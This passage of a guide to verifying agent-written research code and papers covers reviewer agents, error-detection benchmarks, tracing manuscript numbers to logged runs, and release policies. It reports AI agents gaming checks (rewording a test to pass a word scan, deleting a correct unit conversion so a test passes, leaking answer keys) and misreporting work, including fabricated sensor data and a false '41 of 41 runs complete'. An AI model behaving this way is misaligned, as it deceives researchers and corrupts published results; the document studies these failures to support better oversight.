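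A strict reviewer can also block useful work. The pipeline tried six times to reproduce published measurements of Cygnus X-1, a star system that contains a black hole. In one run, the reviewing agent rejected all five submissions of a new tool over weaknesses such as reusing old output files, and the pipeline recovered only 8 of the 14 measurements. Two other runs with the same models recovered all 14. The objections may have been correct, but the group would have had to decide whether they justified losing six results.

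An agent can also pass a check by making only superficial changes. The phrase scan rejected one test file for containing the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text and the reviewing agent approved it, but the test still wrote hand-picked values into its data files. The agent in charge had earlier said that tests must never generate data. Such values are normal in software tests, but a scan for words cannot reliably detect whether a test generates data.

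### Finding errors in whole papers

Reviewing agents can also check a finished analysis, and they have quickly become better at it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark for policy evaluation, the branch of economics that estimates the effects of a tax, subsidy or law. CRED defines mistakes using a list of error types and measures recall, the share of known errors that a model finds. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. The best models found about 83% by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% that July.

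That 99% applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper contains more than one, though the researchers had not yet run that test on all the newest models. The score also covers only the listed types of error. The models' stated confidence is too unreliable for a group to use in deciding which papers need no human review.

Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a group also needs to know a model's precision, the share of its findings that are real errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran a separate precision test in which an expert judged the findings, but they tested the older Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The benchmark therefore gives no precision figure for the model that found 99% of the errors.

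*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark, used 83 published papers with 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them with a precision of 6.1%. A reader would have had to check about 16 findings for each confirmed error, though some of the other 15 may have been real errors that nobody had listed. Running the model again seldom turned up the same errors.

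Later tools were much more precise. *To Err Is Human* (2025) presents a checker built with GPT-5, and experts who examined 316 of its findings in machine learning papers confirmed 83.2%. Its precision was probably higher because it looked only for objective mistakes and ignored matters of judgement such as novelty or significance.

### Checkers that run the code

A model that reads only the text of a paper can't compare it with what the code did. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) shows how much this matters. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

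The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

Reading the code worked better. When the referees stopped during a lapse in funding, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor warned the other agents, one checked its own study, found leaked answers and withdrew the study. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no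 longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

About half of the major criticisms did not overturn the main conclusion, so an author who accepted them all would have abandoned many results that passed the test. But one in five minor criticisms did overturn it, so reading only the major ones would also be a mistake. Some of the criticisms that did not overturn a conclusion may still have been correct about a smaller point.

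Running code did not help the agents interpret their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and rerunning the same analysis will not reveal the miss. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Maier reports that agents missed the same kinds of errors because many ran on the same model families.

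The experiment was unusually well suited to automated checking because agents could rerun almost all of it on a computer. A geologist's reviewing agent can rerun the thickness script, but it can't return to the hillside to check the measurements.

### The dispute over 872 astrophysics errors

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He described an index of about 150,000 papers and an audit of 50,000. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, explains how the audit reached its total in *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026). Most of the 50,000 papers received only a shallow screening for problems such as copied text, leftover chatbot phrases and retractions, and this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, an average of 1.3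 major errors per paper.

Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a 2015 study of how the amount of heavier elements in galaxies has changed over time. Astronomers estimate that amount from a galaxy's light using formulas called calibrations, and different calibrations give different answers. According to the audit, the study's simulations matched the observations only because the comparison mixed calibrations.

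Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so the claim was not an error. The audit's replacement was hard to read and gave too much weight to a single calibration. Astronomers generally avoid this because individual calibrations are uncertain. The agent had found a real subtlety, but it took an expert to see that its correction was worse than the original.

Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own and that people spent time correcting them. This is a strong objection to publishing unchecked findings. But Torrey looked at a few items and did not choose them at random, so we can't tell from this how many of the 872 are real.

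The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez had a better experience with a slower method. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez personally confirmed all five. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a calculation that had already seemed doubtful.

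Five findings are too few to establish a precision rate, and the exercise can't show what the AI missed. Findings are also easier to settle in mathematics. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* distinguishes four kinds of claim that need different kinds of evidence. An expert can check a theorem by going through its assumptions and proof steps or looking for a counterexample. Whether a simulation matches observations, however, depends partly on what astronomers accept as a good match. Much scientific code raises both kinds of question, such as whether a formula is right and whether it was reasonable to use.

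### What false alarms cost

Producing a criticism now costs a few cents, but checking one can take an expert half an hour. The Black Spatula Project, an earlier effort to find errors in papers with AI, was wrong about roughly 10% of the errors it reported. Its founder, Steve Newman, still called finding experts to check them the project's greatest bottleneck, according to a news report quoted in lennxa's blog post *ai checks papers for errors*. lennxa considers the false alarms a small problem, which is reasonable at that error rate but much less so when most findings are false.

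The share of rejections that are false alarms depends on how much of the code is faulty. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 10 of which contain a fault that the tests miss. The strict reviewer in the table has the rates that GPT-5.6 Sol had in the X-ray trial. The lenient reviewer is invented and catches 70% of faults while rejecting 10% of sound changes. An expert takes 20 minutes to check each rejection.

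| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes rejected | 10 | 7 |
| Sound changes rejected | 52 | 9 |
| Expert time to check all rejections | 21 hours | 5 hours |
| Faulty changes approved | 0 | 3 |

The strict reviewer finds three more faults but requires about 15 extra hours. That may be worthwhile for a package that many laboratories use, but not for a set of exploratory plots. After dozens of false alarms, the expert may also stop reading the objections carefully and dismiss a real one.

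The X-ray pipeline avoids most of this cost by sending each rejection back to the coding agent, which repairs the code and resubmits it. In repeated trials, the median cost of writing and reviewing one tool ranged from $6.50 to $82, depending on the coding model. But an agent may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken objection, as happened after a false alarm from an audit in the HelixForge project. The reviewing agent should therefore have to show an input that gives a wrong output before the coding agent changes any calculation.

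People also tend to blame the model when the check is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a team that built automatic checks to test whether agents could revive old software. The team found 28 defects in its own checks, of which 24 penalised correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, it had first blamed the model. Four of the checks required an accuracy that the method in the specification could not reach. The team discovered this by solving every case exactly as the specification instructed. A research group can do the same before it trusts a new check.

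### A review order for a small group

A group of three or four people can't read everything an agent writes, so checks that take little effort should come first and expert reading last. Nobody has tested the following order as a whole, but each step is meant to address a problem described above.

1. Run the tests in a clean copy, including some that the agent has never seen. Reviewing code that fails its tests wastes everyone's time.
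2. Give the specification, the code and the tests to a model from another company in a new session. Leave out the work report and any earlier approval. Ask for the line behind each objection and an input that would give a wrong result, and check which files the model opened, since reviewers often skip some.
3. Have an agent turn the objections into short scripts and run them, including the ones marked as minor. Send the code back for repair where a script produces a wrong result, then return to step 1. An objection to the tests may need only a better test.
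4. Give the objections that no script can settle to someone who knows the subject. These often concern whether a method suits the data, and a model's confidence is a poor guide to them.
5. For the number in the abstract, ask a second person to repeat the calculation from the specification without seeing the code. For a large program, repeating the central step on a few records is more realistic.

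Some material needs a human reader even if every model approves it. The specification comes first, because the coder, the tests and the reviewers all rely on it. Next is any code that converts, merges, recodes or drops data, where most of the faults behind the retractions occurred. A person should also read the expected values and tolerances in the tests, look up the source of every constant, and follow the calculation into any older code it uses. Finally, someone has to read the sentences that interpret the result, because the 936 agents were good at checking numbers but often misinterpreted them.

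For the borehole script, this is a one-page specification, perhaps 20 lines of code, a handful of tests and one sentence in the abstract. In half an hour, a colleague could read all of it and work out the thickness at one borehole with a pocket calculator set to degrees.

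## Tracing each number in a manuscript to its source

If the geologist's group repairs the radian error and the script passes its tests and review, the paper can still be wrong. An abstract written before the repair would still give 19.8 metres for a borehole where the script now gives 18.1. Rerunning the script doesn't change a number that a person or an agent has typed into the manuscript, and a reviewer who reads only the code won't find the error. That reviewer would also miss a median that an agent copied into a column headed "mean", or a result from the practice data that an agent reported as if it came from the field site.

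Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five automated research systems and found reported scores that did not match those of the submitted programs. Where the scoring allowed it, they reran each paper's program and compared its score with the reported one. One paper reported 25.39, but its program scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation, a trial in which the system had changed one part of the method to see what that part contributed. The model that wrote the paper had summaries of every stage of the work and took the score from the wrong one.

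That paper came from Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2. Meng and colleagues could check 12 of its papers this way, and seven failed. Four of those failed because the paper gave another run's score. One of the four understated its own result, so picking the most flattering number can't explain every case. Two more failed because the program tuned its settings only when an environment variable had a particular value. One of those programs scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without it, so even a reader with the right code could get the wrong number.

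### 135 papers on open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much harder test. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these. They also helped write down what a successful paper would have to contain.

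Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification. It had no time limit and could review and improve its work for up to five rounds. It then had to submit a paper, the code and the logs. The agents knew from the specification what the graders would look for, including that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

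| Condition | What it requires | Papers that met it, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The paper matches the code and the records | 21 |
| Completeness | The submission includes every required file and record | 1 |
| Scientific standard | The work meets the conditions the scientist set | 0 |

No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Eleven of the 15 papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that check, as did six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No paper by the other six agents passed it.

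The most common failure, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. The numbers in 85 papers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers reported work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the program had computed them.

One of Claude Fable 5's submissions shows how such a claim can arise without anyone inventing a result. The agent planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script rather than the plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. It missed them because it shared the launch script's error, and tests that an agent writes for its own code can miss errors for the same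 reason.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could read the whole submission. It answered a list of specific questions about each paper, such as whether the reported values traced to recorded outputs, and went through the list four times. An answer counted as a pass only if at least three of the four rounds agreed on it, and a single failed question failed the paper. If passing 90% of the integrity questions had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, all from the same three agents.

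Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the scientists' opinions. The two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had pursued its assigned direction, and on 83% of the major weaknesses that the judge's questions covered. But nobody asked the scientists to compare a paper's numbers with its logs, so this comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of the integrity verdicts.

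### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the agents' files to test whether the 114 failures were fabrication. They searched by hand for the source of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes, and the other 211 were results.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| A recorded result supports the number | 158 |
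| The value exists, but for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| No file contains a source for it | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The researchers had deliberately oversampled numbers that were easy to trace, and correcting for this lowered the share to 81%. The other six may not have been invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

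The misplaced values followed a few patterns.

| Mistake | What the paper reported | What the value was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from another run |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | The error of a different method |
| Wrong level | An average over three random seeds | The result for one seed |
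| Unrelated line | A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A running time of 1.57 seconds |

These look like failures of record-keeping. The judge noted similar slips in other papers, such as a claim of 400 training cycles when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Readers get a wrong result whether a number was invented or misrecorded, but a group that only looks for invented numbers will miss most of the false ones.

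The figure of four in five comes from one benchmark, and two of the study's own authors labelled the numbers. They agreed closely, but when one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the study may have missed some misattributed numbers. Agents that save fewer files would presumably leave more numbers with no source.

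### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's outputs for each value in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87% of the misattributed and other unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. An agent's working folder can contain many thousands of values, so almost any short number turns up somewhere. When the researchers slightly altered numbers to ensure they were wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something. Requiring numbers to appear in a tool's output, as the X-ray astronomy pipeline does, can stop some invented numbers but has the same weakness.

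Their own checker also compares words. It collects the words around a number in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. For every matching value in the result files, it collects the labels attached to that value, such as the column name and the file path. It then calculates

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both sets together × words in the paper's set)

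The checker repeats the calculation for up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the last digits changed. It certifies a number only if the original claim's score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. The human labeller had independently marked the number as coming from the wrong source.

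Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages and candidate sources the human labellers saw. The table gives the results for all 211 labelled numbers.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 had the support they claimed, a precision of 92%. But it would certify only about 23% of the results in a typical paper from the benchmark. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also supported, so a group that treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong. The checker often missed supported numbers because a sentence containing several numbers had made the comparison fail.

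The two methods work best together. Of the numbers the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported. A group could run the checker first, have a model sort the numbers the checker can't settle, and send the doubtful ones to a person. Certification does not test whether the experiment was sound. The checker would certify the geologist's 19.8 metres if the faulty script had written it under the right label.

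The researchers also ran the checker on 99 whole papers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. This may be because the judge's review includes only two or three questions about the source of each paper's numbers, so it mainly covers the headline results. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not label a separate sample of Opus 5.5's numbers.

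### A second judge passes twice as many papers

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent in *Into the Unknown*, so it may have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same questions. Opus passed 12 on integrity, whereas Astra had passed six. Opus passed seven that Astra had failed, and failed one that Astra had passed.

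Both judges found the fewest failures in OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight models. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but that difference between makers could be due to chance. It also ran in different software with different file access, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate.

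In a separate comparison by Lee and colleagues, each model graded the same 52 papers four times. Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Opus. Astra was more consistent, but it could still be consistently too strict. The figure of 114 failures out of 135 is best read as the result from one strict judge. The finding that some agents keep far better records than others is better supported.

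### When the data are missing

A number can trace to a run and still be worthless if the agent invented the run's input data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks, each containing a trap. In the missing-data tasks, for example, the only honest response was to say that the data did not allow an analysis. Of the 231 runs, 34.2% had an integrity problem. In 36 of these the model committed outright misconduct, and a slightly larger number were methodologically unsound but not dishonest.

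In one task, the sensor data file contained nine column headings and no readings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It described vibration and temperature readings from four machines that didn't exist, and recommended a maintenance schedule for them.

The researchers then tested whether the instructions were the cause. The standard prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before finishing the report. They ran the three missing-data tasks three times on each model with those instructions and three times without them.

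| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the report with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Fabricated data without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

Yang, Liu and Xu conclude that pressure to finish affects whether agents admit to making up data, but not whether they do it. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on whether the undisclosed cases are already counted in the first row. If they are, the number of runs with made-up data barely changed. If they are additional, it fell from 49 to 37. Either way, the counts don't support the paper's broader statement that every model made up data in all the missing-data tasks.

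The models are also several generations old, and the authors did the labelling themselves without measuring how well they agreed. Still, a group should remove any instruction that forbids an agent to give up, since doing so is easy.

Disclosing a limitation isn't enough to fix a paper. Agents in the study often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the tables and recommendations unchanged. A more reliable safeguard is a record of exactly which file each run read and how many rows it contained, which would have shown zero rows for the sensor task.

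### Generating the numbers instead of typing them

Most misattributed numbers get into a paper when somebody copies them there. People often paste tables into a manuscript by hand, which can leave the paper with numbers from different versions of the analysis. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (Bennett, 2025) describes how one group of particle physicists avoids this. TELOS requires a single command that reruns the whole analysis and writes each table and figure to its own file, which the manuscript loads.

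For numbers in the text, the analysis defines a named placeholder. In LaTeX, the typesetting language that many scientists use, the geologist's script might write this line to a file:

```
\newcommand{\MeanThickness}{16.4}
```

The abstract then contains `\MeanThickness` where the number should go. If the group repairs the script and reruns it, the abstract changes too.

Each generated file also needs a provenance record. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a manuscript-writing system, lists most of the necessary fields, but this part of the system doesn't have working software yet. The last row of the table is an addition based on the misattribution study.

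| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Code version | Whether the number predates a repair |
| Data hash, a short code computed from the file's contents | Whether the input has changed by even one character |
| Random seed | Whether a rerun should give exactly the same number |
| Command, with all options | Which settings and which subset of the data the run used |
| Software environment | Whether library versions or environment variables differed |
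| Quantity, unit and group | What the number actually measures |

A group that uses an agent can add these requirements to its project rules and take the following steps before submitting a paper.

1. Have the analysis save every result to a file with a descriptive label. "mean_true_thickness_m" is much easier to check than "out2".
2. Have the script write the provenance record itself. It should refuse to run if the code has unsaved changes, because the version number would then be wrong.
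3. Generate all tables, figures and placeholders from the saved results. Look through the manuscript for typed numbers that remain, and either replace them or note their source.
4. Make a fresh copy of the project, delete all saved results, confirm the data hash and rebuild the paper with one command.
5. Compare the rebuilt paper with the manuscript, and explain every number that differs.

Deleting the saved results in the fourth step is important. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) warns that a script can "reproduce" a table by copying results already in the folder, which doesn't show whether the analysis still works. An agent told to make the rebuild succeed could easily do this.

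The input data also have to stay fixed. *Rxiv-Maker* (2025), a tool that runs analysis scripts while it assembles a manuscript, demonstrates this feature with a script that downloads the latest preprint statistics each time. That keeps the paper current, but a reader who rebuilds it a year later will get different numbers. For a research result, the group should store the downloaded file and its hash.

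This technology already existed in 2020, when *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* described Maneage, a system that builds the software, runs the analysis and produces the finished PDF from a copy of the project. Long simulations are harder to include. Bennett's single command covers the analysis, but fully reproducing the supercomputer runs that supply its data is still a goal. In these cases, a group can rebuild the paper from the stored simulation output and rerun one small simulation as a check.

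A lighter version may suit a group that doesn't want to reorganise its whole project. For part of its results, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) copies numbers from lines that its scripts print. Each line carries a tag, and a list published with the code matches the tags to sentences in the paper, so a reader can look up any of these numbers even though the manuscript isn't automated. Some of the scripts also print hashes of the files they read.

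In the system that Meng and colleagues built, an agent drafting a paper similarly tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment log, and a program checks that the number is within 5% of the logged value. Over 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched, and most of the mismatches were false alarms, such as the memory size of a processor. When the team reran the programs behind 12 of the papers, every score matched the paper. These results come from the system's own developers. The check can also miss errors because the agent chooses the line. If it picks a line about the wrong experiment that contains the same value, the number passes.

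Tagging each number with its source doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate either. One of the 15 papers described a method guided by a language model, but its program never called one.

Such records are still uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 automated research systems, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. A reader with only the code can often produce a number but can't tell whether it is the one the paper should have reported.

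### One table cell, traced to its run

Suppose the geologist's corrected manuscript has a table of thicknesses, and the cell for borehole 7 contains 18.1 metres. The generated table file has this record for the cell:

```
value:    18.126
quantity: true thickness, metres, borehole 7
code:     version a41c9e2, no unsaved changes
data:     boreholes.csv, 40 rows, hash 5be07d
seed:     none
command:  python thickness.py boreholes.csv
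```

A colleague first confirms that the code version comes after the repair of the radian error. The colleague then hashes the group's original data file and gets 5be07d, so the run used the real measurements. In that file, borehole 7 has a drilled length of 20.0 metres and a dip of 25 degrees. Running the command on a clean copy gives 18.126 again, which matches the expected value in the group's 25-degree test. The value rounds to 18.1, and the row and column of the table describe the same quantity as the record. The check takes a few minutes. The 19.8 metres in the old abstract would have failed at the first step, because the code version in its record would be from before the repair.

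### The right value from the wrong source

Suppose the new abstract gives the bed's mean true thickness as 18.1 metres, but the mean over all 40 boreholes is 16.4 metres. The agent that drafted the abstract took 18.1 from borehole 7, perhaps because that value was near the top of the results file.

| Check | 18.1 in the table | 18.1 in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Does the value occur in the outputs? | Yes | Yes |
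| Does it come from the repaired code and the real data? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a rerun give the same value? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the record describe the same quantity as the text? | Yes | No, it describes one borehole |

Only the last check fails. The word-matching checker would probably withhold its certificate too, though for a less direct reason. Say it compares the words "bed", "mean", "true" and "thickness" in the abstract with the labels "true", "thickness" and "borehole-7" in the file. Two words are shared and there are five distinct words in all, so the score is

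2 / √(5 × 4) = 0.45

The score of 0.45 is well above the threshold of 0.12. But the checker also tries nearby values, such as 17.9 and 18.3, as decoys. With 40 boreholes in the file, another one probably has a thickness of 17.9, and its labels would also score 0.45. The manuscript's number doesn't score higher than its decoys, so the checker passes it to a person.

Using the placeholder `\MeanThickness`, which inserts 16.4, would have prevented this mistake. But if the agent had used the placeholder for borehole 7 instead, the paper would have built without an error and shown 18.1 every time. For the few numbers in the abstract and conclusions, someone therefore has to open each number's record and compare its description of the quantity with the sentence that uses it.

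## Releasing agent-written code and correcting errors

As long as the geologist's script stays on the group's computers, the radian error can spoil only the group's papers. Once the group releases the script, other people may install it, copy a few lines from it or use its output as the expected answer in their tests. Their agents may do the same without mentioning it. In the software study by Wang and colleagues, agents seldom noticed faults in the code they were building on, even though they had written it.

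### One fault in three packages

In an invented example, nobody has found the radian error, and the group releases its function as a Python package called dipfix. The documentation gives 19.8 metres in a worked example. Two other packages then inherit the error.

Coalvol estimates how much coal a seam contains and calls the dipfix function every time it runs. One paper uses Coalvol on a seam that dips at 31 degrees.

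Aquimap maps underground water and is written in another programming language. Its maintainers ask an agent to rewrite the dipfix function and match the original's output. The agent's first version converts degrees to radians and gives 18.1 metres for the worked example. The test requires 19.8, so the agent removes the conversion and the test passes. A second paper uses aquimap on an aquifer that dips at 32 degrees.

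| Paper | Dip | Correct thickness for 20 m drilled | Faulty thickness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole paper (dipfix) | 25° | 18.1 m | 19.8 m | 9% too high |
| Coal paper (coalvol) | 31° | 17.1 m | 18.3 m | 7% too high |
| Aquifer paper (aquimap) | 32° | 17.0 m | 16.7 m | 2% too low |

All three faulty values look plausible. The errors differ in size and direction because the cosine of the unconverted number rises and falls many times between 0 and 60, so no single factor can correct all three papers.

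Eventually somebody tries a bed that dips at 20 degrees, gets 8.2 metres where a pocket calculator gives 18.8, and reports the bug. The group releases a corrected version, dipfix 1.1, and Coalvol gives correct results as soon as its users install that version. But many research groups pin the exact version of every package so that they can repeat an old analysis, and those groups will keep reproducing the error.

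The repair doesn't fix Aquimap, which has its own copy of the fault and a test that still expects 19.8. A review article that averages published coal estimates is even harder to correct, because its authors never installed any of the three packages and won't get any software warning.

A real fault in the Willoughby–Hoye chemistry scripts spread among users in much the same way for five years. With agents, faults can also spread by the aquimap route. An agent can rewrite code in a new language in an afternoon, and the new version can include both the original fault and a test that would fail if someone fixed it.

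### What to publish with the code

Someone outside the group who suspects a result is wrong needs enough material to find the error without the group's help. They need the code, a list of the exact package versions it ran with, the tests with their expected values, the specification, and the data or a sample of it. A permanent archive should hold a copy, because project pages move and disappear.

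A release of agent-written code should also show which parts the agent wrote and how someone checked each one. A corrected dipfix could include this table.

| Part | Written by | How the group checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The geologist | A colleague read it |
| Thickness function | The agent (model and version) | Values worked by hand at 25 and 60 degrees; a colleague read the code |
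| Refusal of blank dips | The agent | A test with a missing dip |
| Tests at 25 and 60 degrees | The geologist | Both fail on the old, faulty version |
| Six further tests | The agent | Not checked independently |
| Plotting code | The agent | The geologist looked at the figure |

The fifth row records a gap, so users know to read those six tests before relying on them.

Some of the reasoning behind agent-written code exists only in a conversation with the agent. King and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record important decisions in the project itself, in comments or a decision log, and to share the instruction files that shaped the agent's behaviour. They also recommend saving to backed-up storage any conversation that contains important information recorded nowhere else. Their wildfire team recorded its decisions and reasons in the project's public issue tracker, including how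 it resolved awkward cases. If the geologist's group had logged "dip is in degrees" in this way, a user reading the faulty function could have compared it with that entry.

### What software reviewers require in 2026

Organisations that review research software have changed their rules because of agents. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), which publishes short papers about research packages, used to expect about three months of developer time behind each submission. Smith (2026), in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future*, explains that an agent can now sometimes produce that much code in three days or even three hours. JOSS therefore looks for evidence of research use, design decisions and good practice, such as thorough tests, documentation and versioned releases. A project developed in private needs at least six months of public history before submission.

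JOSS also requires authors to disclose in every paper whether they used generative AI. Those who did must name the tools and versions and describe where they used them and what the tools did. They must also affirm that people reviewed, modified and validated all the generated material and made the main design decisions. An incomplete or inaccurate disclosure counts as an ethical violation, and the penalties range from rejection without review to a report to the authors' institution. Authors must archive the code before the journal accepts the paper.

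rOpenSci, which organises volunteer reviews of packages in the R language, kept its scope unchanged. Under the preliminary policy in rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), authors who used AI describe how they used it and affirm that they carefully reviewed everything it generated. One sample disclosure explains that the authors weren't proficient in C and had a language model write most of the C code, which tells a reviewer to look hard at the tests for that part. Another describes authors who generated all their tests but stepped through each one by hand.

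rOpenSci and its Python counterpart, pyOpenSci, both rely on volunteer reviewers. rOpenSci worries that reviewers could put more thought into a package than its authors did, and it warns authors that heavy AI use may make reviewers harder to find. pyOpenSci drafted a disclosure policy partly so that its volunteers would not be the first people to review generated code.

These rules provide better evidence that somebody took responsibility for the code than that the code is right. The geologist could sincerely affirm having reviewed a 20-line function and still have missed the error in its units. Six months of public history gives users time to find a fault, but only if the package has users whose data expose it. rOpenSci itself points out that disclosure can backfire, because one reviewer may ignore tests that an AI wrote while another examines them closely.

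The affirmations also don't suit some careful projects. Philip Ewels's comparison of RustQC with the old tools is strong evidence of correctness, but it may not count as having "reviewed" and "modified" all of the generated code. Such a group should describe the comparison in its disclosure instead of just ticking the box.

Rules at other journals and at funders vary and change often, so a group has to read the current ones before it submits. A statement on AI use can be short. In the wildfire team's paper in *PLOS Computational Biology*, King and colleagues name the tools they used for the literature review and for editing, and state that they identified the ten rules without AI.

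### What an independent rerun can find

If the code breaks during a CODECHECK rerun, the checker tells the authors where, they repair it, and the checker tries again. Once it works, the checker issues the certificate and helps archive the paper, code, data and rerun together.

Eglen and Nüst's talk *CODECHECK* lists the usual causes of trouble: file paths that exist only on the authors' computer, scripts that need manual help to run, missing instructions or libraries, and differences between operating systems. According to the slides, no reproduction had yet ended in failure. Authors can repair their code during the check, which makes this record less impressive, but the repairs help anyone who later wants to use the code.

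The scheme deliberately requires only that the code worked once for someone else. The slides describe the checker comparing the new results with the authors' results, but they also state that nobody checks the contents of the output files. The difference matters for some faults, so a reader should open the certificate to see what the checker compared.

| Fault | If the checker only counts output files | If the checker also compares the numbers with the paper |
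|---|---|---|
| A file path that exists only on the author's computer | Found | Found |
| An outdated number in the abstract | Missed | Found |
| A result that depends on the order of the files | Missed | Found if the two computers order them differently |
| Degrees treated as radians | Missed | Missed |
| Invented input data | Missed | Missed |

In the last two rows, the rerun matches the paper perfectly because it repeats the same fault.

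According to the slides, it is "very easy to cheat the system", but this is unimportant. That is reasonable when the authors know what their code does, but riskier when an agent has prepared the files for the rerun. A script that copies saved results into the output folder would pass, and the authors might not know it was doing this.

Eglen and Nüst also propose rerunning code automatically over time to learn when it stops working. These reruns could help with silent errors if they also compared the new numbers with the published ones. Rerunning the coal paper's code with dipfix 1.1 would lower a thickness in its results from 18.3 to 17.1 metres, and the researchers would see that the published figure needed attention.

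### When somebody finds a fault after publication

A group that learns of a fault in released code should work through these steps.

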